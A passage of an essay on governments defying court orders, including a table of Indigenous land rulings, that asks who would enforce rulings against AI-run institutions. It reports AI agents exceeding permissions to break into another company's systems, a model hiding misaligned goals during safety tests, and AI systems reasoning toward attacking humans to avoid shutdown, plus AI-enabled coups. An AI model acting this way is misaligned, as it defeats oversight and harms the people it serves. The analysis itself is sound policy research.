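Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent president. Parrillo's 82 contempt findings average about one a year since 1945, which roughly matches what they recalled. But contempt is a more serious finding than a ruling that an agency violated an order, and Parrillo also included cases about lawyers' misconduct, so dividing one figure by the other would not measure the increase. Still, these differences in definition alone can't easily explain such a large increase.

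Even a judge can find it difficult to decide what counts as a violation. After one judge barred the Education Department from ending school mental health grants, the department at first limited the money to six months. Sixteen states called this a way around the injunction, and the department replied that the order did not forbid it. The judge had not ruled on the dispute when the Associated Press published its count.

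The White House says that higher courts have overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it will keep complying with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain, of a conservative legal group, says that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". His claim about appeals has some support, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the disobedience, or did both. But a party must normally obey an order until a higher court suspends or reverses it, so winning later does not excuse disobedience in the meantime. These victories also make defiance less risky. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in a June 2025 dissent that the Supreme Court "rewards noncompliance". The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

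The most informative immigration figure is the government's own count of 52 violations of court orders in 547 cases since December 2025. A senior Justice Department official reported it after a New Jersey judge, Michael Farbiarz, ordered an accounting, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. By that count, officials violated orders in at most 9.5% of the cases. The violations included moving detainees out of the state and deporting one person despite a judge's order to keep them in the country.

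Lawfare, a legal news site, notes that some of the New Jersey violations did not appear in the court's own files. Courts do not label cases by whether someone disobeyed an order, and judges have no standard wording for it. Counts based on court records therefore miss some violations. They also combine serious violations with trivial ones. Lawfare found that violations in such cases ranged from slightly late filings to unlawful deportations. Pompilio keeps a running list in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* and asks readers to report errors.

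Ordering senior officials to testify seems to work better than fining the government. Just Security, another legal site, argues that officials tend to comply when a judge does this, and cites a case in which the administration gave way to Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota. The Colorado case followed the same pattern, but a few cases cannot show how reliable the method is. If it does work, shame may still have some force, because a senior official has to explain the disobedience in public and under oath.

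### The cases side by side

The table below compares fifteen rulings covered in earlier sections. In ten of them, the losing government also commanded the security forces at the site, but the results ranged from Wisconsin escorting spearfishers to Kenya carrying out evictions. The column on the consequences of defiance is a judgement, since no government has published its own estimate.

The table can't show how often governments obey courts. People remember *Worcester* because Georgia resisted it, while rulings that officials carry out within a week rarely have books written about them. The table also leaves out peoples who could not afford a lawyer and orders that judges chose not to issue because the government might disobey. It is safer to compare different periods within a single dispute, such as Georgia in March 1832 and January 1833, or Brazil under Bolsonaro and Lula, because the court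 and the people who sued stayed the same. Even these comparisons can't isolate a single cause, because more than one thing changed between the periods.

| Ruling | Who lost | Who commanded the force | What defiance would have cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worcester*, 1832 | Georgia | Georgia's governor, unless the president stepped in | Almost nothing in March 1832; a possible clash with Jackson by January 1833 | Georgia freed the prisoners and gave away the land |
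| Standing Bear, 1879 | The US Army and Interior Department | The army | Public anger and perhaps contempt | The army freed the 26 petitioners and sent back other Ponca who left |
| *Winans*, 1905 | Two landowners | Federal marshals | Fines or jail | The Yakama won access to the riverbank |
| *Winters*, 1908 | Settlers upstream | Federal marshals | Fines or jail | The tribes won water but lacked the money to use much of it |
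| *Sioux Nation*, 1980 | The United States | Payment needed no force | An unpaid court judgment | The government paid; the Sioux refused the money and did not get the land |
| Washington fishing, 1974 and 1979 | Washington State | Federal officers, on Boldt's orders | Loss of control over the fishery | The tribes' share neared half by the mid-1980s |
| Washington culverts, 2013 | Washington State | Force was little use; the legislature controlled the money | Possible contempt | Work continues, but the state expects to miss the 2030 deadline |
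| *Voigt*, 1983 | Wisconsin | County sheriffs and state wardens | Contempt of a federal court | The state protected the spearers and the protests faded |
| *Marshall*, 1999 | Canada | Federal fisheries officers and police | Unclear, because nobody had defined the right | Marshall's convictions fell; the wider right is still undefined |
| *Sesana*, 2006 | Botswana | Botswana's government | Criticism abroad | The named applicants could return; most others needed permits |
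| Fosen, 2021 | Norway | Norway's government | Protests and embarrassment | The herders settled and the turbines still run |
| ADPF 709, from 2020 | Brazil | The president | Little for Bolsonaro while he held office | Mining spread until 2023, then slowed under Lula |
| Awas Tingni, 2001 | Nicaragua | Nicaragua's government | Indigenous votes in the 2006 election | The community got title, but the settlers stayed |
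| Ogiek, 2017 and 2022 | Kenya | Kenya's police and forest guards | Diplomatic criticism | Kenya has neither paid nor issued title |
| *McGirt*, 2020 | Oklahoma | State and local police, who needed judges to imprison anyone | Voided convictions | Courts applied it to major crimes; officials resist it elsewhere |

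## Who would enforce a ruling for humans against AI-run institutions

People, from General Crook to the sheriffs of northern Wisconsin, decided whether each of those fifteen rulings took effect. Governments have begun to give official work to artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers expect AI systems to take over most of it. An AI-run institution would be an agency, company or court in which AI systems make and carry out most of the decisions. No court has yet had to make such an institution return land, so predictions about enforcement rest mostly on argument, which the older cases can help to test.

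### A town wins its case

Suppose a state land agency has a human director and a small staff, while AI systems handle its records, payments and negotiations. The systems reclassify 2,000 acres of a town's common pasture as surplus and transfer the land to a company that builds data centres. They also stop the grazing payments that many residents live on. The town sues, and a judge orders the agency to return the land and repay $4 million.

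The court's order first has to reach the agency's AI systems as an instruction. Today a government lawyer would read the order and tell the agency what to do, partly because the lawyer has a reputation to protect and will appear before the same judge again. An AI system has no such career concerns, but it will carry out the order if its designers ranked court orders above the agency's own instructions, or if it obeys a director who tells it to comply.

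Awards of money are the easier part of a ruling to enforce. A payments officer releases what a court has awarded because that is the job, and could be fired for refusing. An automated payments system might release the money faster, but whoever controls its rules could block every payment to the town with one change, without persuading any clerks to cooperate.

Returning the land requires a registrar to restore the town's title and someone to remove the company's machines from the pasture. Sheriff's deputies would normally remove the machines, because the sheriff pays them and usually has to win elections. If autonomous machines guard the site, the deputies may not be able to get in. If the deputies' equipment runs on AI from the company's AI supplier, the supplier might be able to stop the deputies.

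The judge could hold the director in contempt, but courts do not generally jail people for failing to do something they cannot do, and the director may be unable to make the systems comply. The judge cannot jail the systems, and they have no colleagues to shame them into complying. The judge could order someone to switch them off, but that would also stop payments to every other town. The judge would also depend on records that the same systems keep to find out whether the agency had obeyed.

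### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

The lawyer, the clerk and the deputy each have reasons to do their part, and the state needs to keep people like them willing to work for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. The term means the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. But according to the paper, institutions also serve people because they need people to run them, and this influence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

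States have needed taxes, skilled workers and motivated soldiers from their citizens, which gave governments reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such a state can listen less to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, the government could tax that output instead of people's wages.

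A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot do too much harm to their families and neighbours, or those forces may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and better surveillance would make protests easier to stop before they grew.

Rights might then survive only on paper. People could still vote and the town could still sue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft legislation and even to tell them what the law was. Kulveit and colleagues expect laws made this way to become harder for people to use, so the town might need an AI system to understand why it had lost its pasture.

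They think governments would automate anyway, because rival states were doing it and it would save money. A leader who wants control would also find AI officials attractive because they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Big Snake and Standing Bear's group each depended on finding a soldier with such convictions, and only Standing Bear's group found one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that this can happen without AI systems disobeying instructions, misunderstanding them or conspiring with each other. The land agency's systems might be raising revenue exactly as the legislature asked. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but puts less weight on taxes. He thinks ordinary people have leverage because they can vote, strike or rebel, and because their work is needed.

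Norway gives some support to his doubts about taxes. It earns a great deal from oil and gas, yet its government still answered to the Sámi protesters, at least with an apology and negotiations. But the protesters had pressured it by blocking ministries whose staff needed to get to their desks. The same blockade would hardly slow a ministry that ran in a data centre.

Indigenous peoples are a partial test of the argument, because the governments that ruled them often needed little from them except land. Georgia did not need Cherokee taxes or votes. The United States did not need the few thousand tribal fishers in Washington either, but it spent years enforcing their treaty, with many boat patrols. A state can therefore protect people it does not need. The federal government probably did so in Washington because the courts and officers who protected the tribes also served everyone else, and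 letting a state ignore one judgment might have made the next harder to enforce. If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary, enforcement of rulings for humans would depend on someone else having a use for the courts.

### Living on property

One hopeful answer is that AI-run companies would want courts to protect their own contracts and property. People who owned property would not also have to be useful. Retired people, for example, live comfortably on savings and investments. Each of them is far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law protects them, so they do not live in fear of everyone else robbing them. On this view, the law could protect humans in the same way from AI systems that were collectively much stronger.

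A ruling for humans against AI-run institutions would protect people only if somebody enforced it. Police officers have reasons to protect a retired person's property. They expect to grow old themselves, have parents with savings, and would be punished by their superiors for ignoring a burglary. AI systems might have none of these reasons. Chimpanzees could not have kept people out of their forests by agreeing on property rules among themselves, because people had no reason to follow those rules. The Cherokee had a treaty and a Supreme Court ruling, but Georgia still distributed their land by lottery.

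People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of a country's wealth and earn 3 per cent a year on it, while AI-run firms own the other 10 per cent and earn 8 per cent. If both reinvest everything, the firms catch up in about 46 years. They catch up sooner if people have to spend some of their income on food. The Muscogee lost much of their land partly through sales.

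People could avoid this by owning shares in the AI-run firms, which would earn them the higher return. This is probably the best argument for property. But a shareholder has only a claim against the company, and if it stops paying dividends, the shareholder has to go to court, as the town did.

### AI officials that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could try to make the officials themselves law-abiding. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents to obey human laws. They define these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Obeying the law matters especially in government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it essential to verify, before giving agents official power, that they will follow the law even when someone instructs them not to. Such a system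 would refuse if the land agency's director told it to keep the pasture after the ruling.

The law does not normally treat software as able to have duties. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) says the main innovation of the law-following AI proposal is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, who would also have rights. She looks for precedents in existing law, including Spanish law.

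Dragu and Polborn argue that human officials have to coordinate to resist an abusive order. Law-following AI officials would have a large advantage here, because thousands of copies of the same system would all refuse together, and a leader could not get around them by finding a more obliging clerk.

The same uniformity would make a mistake worse, because every copy would make it. It would also concentrate power in whoever could change the system, since a single software update could change how every copy treats the courts overnight. A president who wants such a change today has to replace officials one at a time, and some are protected from dismissal.

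It is also hard to know whether a system will keep obeying once it has power. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, meaning one with goals its developers did not want. During safety testing, the model decided to pretend to be aligned and hide its real goal until it had passed. An AI official could likewise hide its goals to pass an examination on constitutional law. Because the researchers made the model misaligned on purpose, the experiment shows that a model can deceive its testers but not how often this would happen.

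Even a system that sincerely followed the law would have to decide whose reading of it to follow. Executives in most of the earlier cases had a legal argument for what they did. In Oklahoma's dispute over hunting, state officials read the law in opposite ways, so a game warden trying to follow the law could not have obeyed both sides.

One workable rule would require AI systems to follow a court's specific order until a higher court suspends it, and otherwise to follow the executive's lawyers. This would stop open defiance, such as the refusal to free the missionaries in *Worcester*, but would do less to stop evasion. A system that followed the Colorado release order literally could have freed the detainee and arrested him again at once, as ICE officers did. To prevent this, designers would have to make the systems follow a court's reasoning as well as its orders, and apply that reasoning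 to people who had never sued. That would give judges more power than they have over human agencies, which can lawfully decline to extend a ruling to other people's cases.

Machines that follow the law would not have protected a people when the law itself authorized taking their land. An army of perfectly law-abiding machines would have enforced both the Treaty of New Echota and the sale of the Kiowa reservation.

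O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many important questions open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises how more than forty scholars discussed some of these questions over three days in August 2025, without claiming that they agreed. If developers could solve the problems of verification and interpretation, law-following AI would probably help the town more than any of the other proposals, because it would comply without anyone having to force it.

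### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein do not assume that AI systems will want to obey. They argue that governments should give them an incentive to do so by letting them make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as capable as people that can carry out long plans. The argument applies even if such systems are not conscious, as long as they behave as if they were pursuing goals.

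Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and has the legal right to do so. A system that could foresee this would have reason to resist, and because governments would side with the owner, it might treat people in general as a threat. Salib and Goldstein simplify the conflict to two players, humans and AIs. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

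| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The AIs do better by attacking either way, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

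Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A promise never to delete them would help a little, but humans would lose something by making it, and the AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep it. The promise also works only with some payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of that to stop them from attacking. Humans would also have to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, and the two shares would add up to more than 3,999.

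Nor could the two sides rely on a contract not to fight, because if one of them broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the loser's case. Salib and Goldstein write more generally that neither side can credibly commit not to "capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts". A court can still enforce a small contract. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and sue if the person refused to provide the time.

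Each small trade in the model gives both sides 3, and they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking. Further trades would add to these gains and an attack would end all trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

Peace is still not the only stable outcome. If either side expects the other to attack, it should attack first, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this and think legal rights would help here too, by signalling that humans intend to trade. Peace also depends on the trading having no known end. If both sides knew the date of the last trade, each would gain more by attacking than by continuing once fewer than 1,667 trades were left, and so would have reason to strike first.

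In the model, a gain next year is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. For two sides that trade once a day, this happens if they discount future gains by about 20 per cent a year. If they trade once a week, a little over 3 per cent a year is enough.

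The proposal would help the town most by giving AI systems property, and so something to lose. In the compliance inequality, the penalty for defiance would no longer be zero. A judge could fine the land agency's systems or bar them from making certain contracts. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the new rights, such as keeping records of how the systems used their computing power, not buying weapons, and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They suggest penalties large enough to outweigh the power a system would gain by breaking the rules.

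Someone would still have to collect the fine. Salib and Goldstein expect judges and police to follow the law by default, because law coordinates many people's actions and individual officials rarely depart from it. That expectation is reasonable while those officials are people. If AI systems ran the police as well as the land agency, the institutions responsible for enforcing the town's rights would already be on the agency's side.

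### When people have little to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could gain from hiring people even if they did every job better, because of comparative advantage. For example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. Betty needs a full hour but charges only $300, so Alice gains by hiring her, even though Alice is better at both law and taxes.

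An AI system might do the same. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose goal is to find prime numbers. It can maintain computers better than any person, but there are infinitely many primes, so any computing time it spends on repairs is time it could have spent finding more of them. It therefore hires people to do the repairs.

Whether this works depends on what the system is short of. A system short of advanced computer chips, which humans do not need to live, could pay people in electricity or medicine and still benefit. A system short of energy, which humans do need, would do the repairs itself because it would use less energy than a human worker. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

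The peace would weaken well before the gains from trade disappeared. If the AIs earned 0.3 from each trade instead of 3, they would need 16,667 trades to gain as much as they would from an attack. At one trade a day, they would do better to attack if they valued gains a year away even 3 per cent less than gains today.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, each side could offer things the other wanted. Georgia, however, mainly wanted the Cherokee's land, which was worth more to the people entering the lottery than any trade with the Cherokee would have been. The data-centre company in the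 example also wants the town's pasture, and perhaps its electricity, more than anything the residents could make.

A people can usually trade its land only once. Salib and Goldstein note that trade in resources could keep the peace only until all the resources had been sold, after which people would need useful labour to offer. They also accept that no legal rights would restrain a system so powerful that it risked nothing by attacking. Their proposal is meant for the period before such a system exists, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

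### Keeping people in charge of force, computers or money

A more direct safeguard is to keep at least one essential tool under human control. Human officers could command the police, human technicians could control the data centres that run the agency's systems, or human officials could be required to approve every large payment. A judge would then have someone to give an order to, as Judge Boldt did when federal officers took over Washington's fishery. The judge in the pasture case could order a data-centre operator to cut off the agency's computing power until it gave the pasture back.

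Control over computing power is probably the most useful of these for a court, because every AI system needs it and a few people could cut it off without a fight. But cutting it off could also shut down hospitals and water systems if they share the same machines. Control over a payment system is easier to use in proportion. The court could require the agency to deposit $4 million in an account controlled only by a court clerk, and pay the residents from it whether or not the agency agreed. The payment would not return the land, as the Sioux found when the United States paid for the Black Hills.

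Mowshowitz doubts that rules requiring human oversight would last. Countries and companies that kept people involved in decisions would compete with others that did not, and AI systems could pay a person to pose as the decision-maker. The overseers might also know that they understood less than the system did and that their employers would replace them if they kept slowing it down. A technician who received the judge's order would face a similar problem if the agency's systems warned her that a shutdown would do great harm and she could not check the warning.

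Human control can also give too few people too much power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

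Such a leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to him. He could also hide a secret loyalty in systems that appeared to serve everyone, or keep the most capable systems to himself and use them to plan a coup or build weapons. A court that ruled against him would be worse off than the Supreme Court was under Jackson, because Jackson needed other people's cooperation for most of what he did. The Senate, for example, ratified his removal treaty by only one vote.

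Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which would help the town's judge. If the court, the land agency and the police used systems from different companies, the court could have its own system inspect the agency's records, and no single supplier could disable all three. The systems might still make the same mistakes if their suppliers had trained them in similar ways.

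Someone who used AI to seize power might also lose that power to the AI. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a person would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI did take over, a court could hardly rely on that person's ambition to protect everyone else.

### AI systems and rules in 2026

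So far, attempts to make AI systems obey rules have mostly relied on the companies that build them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their permissions and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

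The agents' conduct suggests that developers cannot yet promise a court that an AI official will follow its instructions, let alone the law. The shelved release is more encouraging, because people at the company could still hold back a system they did not trust. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and a company under more pressure from competitors might decide differently.

Governments have some power over the companies. In the European Union, the European Commission can fine firms that provide general-purpose AI models. In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 promising internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. A judge hearing the town's case could use the European rule as a model. She would have more success ordering a company to fix or withdraw its system, and fining it for each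 day of delay, than trying to punish the system.

This method depends on the company being weaker than the state and being run by people who care about losing money. Both are still true. A fine might work less well on a company that AI systems ran for their own purposes, and the state might hesitate to impose one if it relied on that company for tax revenue and policing.

### Where the comparison with tribes breaks down

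Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with the culture of Indigenous peoples in North America today. They describe Indigenous art and learning as in some ways more vibrant than ever, although these peoples have little influence over the states they live in. They call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people could not meet their basic needs. A people could move quickly from the first to the second, as the Cherokee did between the 1820s and 1838.

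The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI officials. Developers could try to design them to obey the Supreme Court, an option nobody had with Jackson's officials. An AI clerk would also have no use for the land that Georgia's judges and jurors stood to gain from the lottery. AI systems could make some kinds of compliance much easier. An agency that lost one resident's case could find everyone in the same position and correct their records within a day, instead of waiting for each of them to sue. A court could check every payment instead of relying on an official's sworn statement.

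It may also be too optimistic, because the tribes could usually find powerful people outside the institution that was harming them. The fishing tribes had the federal government, and the Ogiek had a court outside Kenya. If AI systems ran most governments and large companies, the town might have nobody like that to turn to. A country that had kept people in charge might sympathise but be too weak to help.

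Several peoples also won by waiting. The Yanomami got large-scale protection after Brazil changed presidents, and the Supreme Court revived Marshall's view of tribal sovereignty more than a century after the Cherokee removal. Both outcomes depended on new people taking office. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. If so, waiting for a better government would not work.

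The Cherokee had no say in how the United States organised its army or chose its president, but people today still write the rules for the AI systems that governments buy, and can refuse to buy them. The town's position would be much stronger if its state had decided, before automating the land agency, which court orders the systems must follow and who could switch them off.
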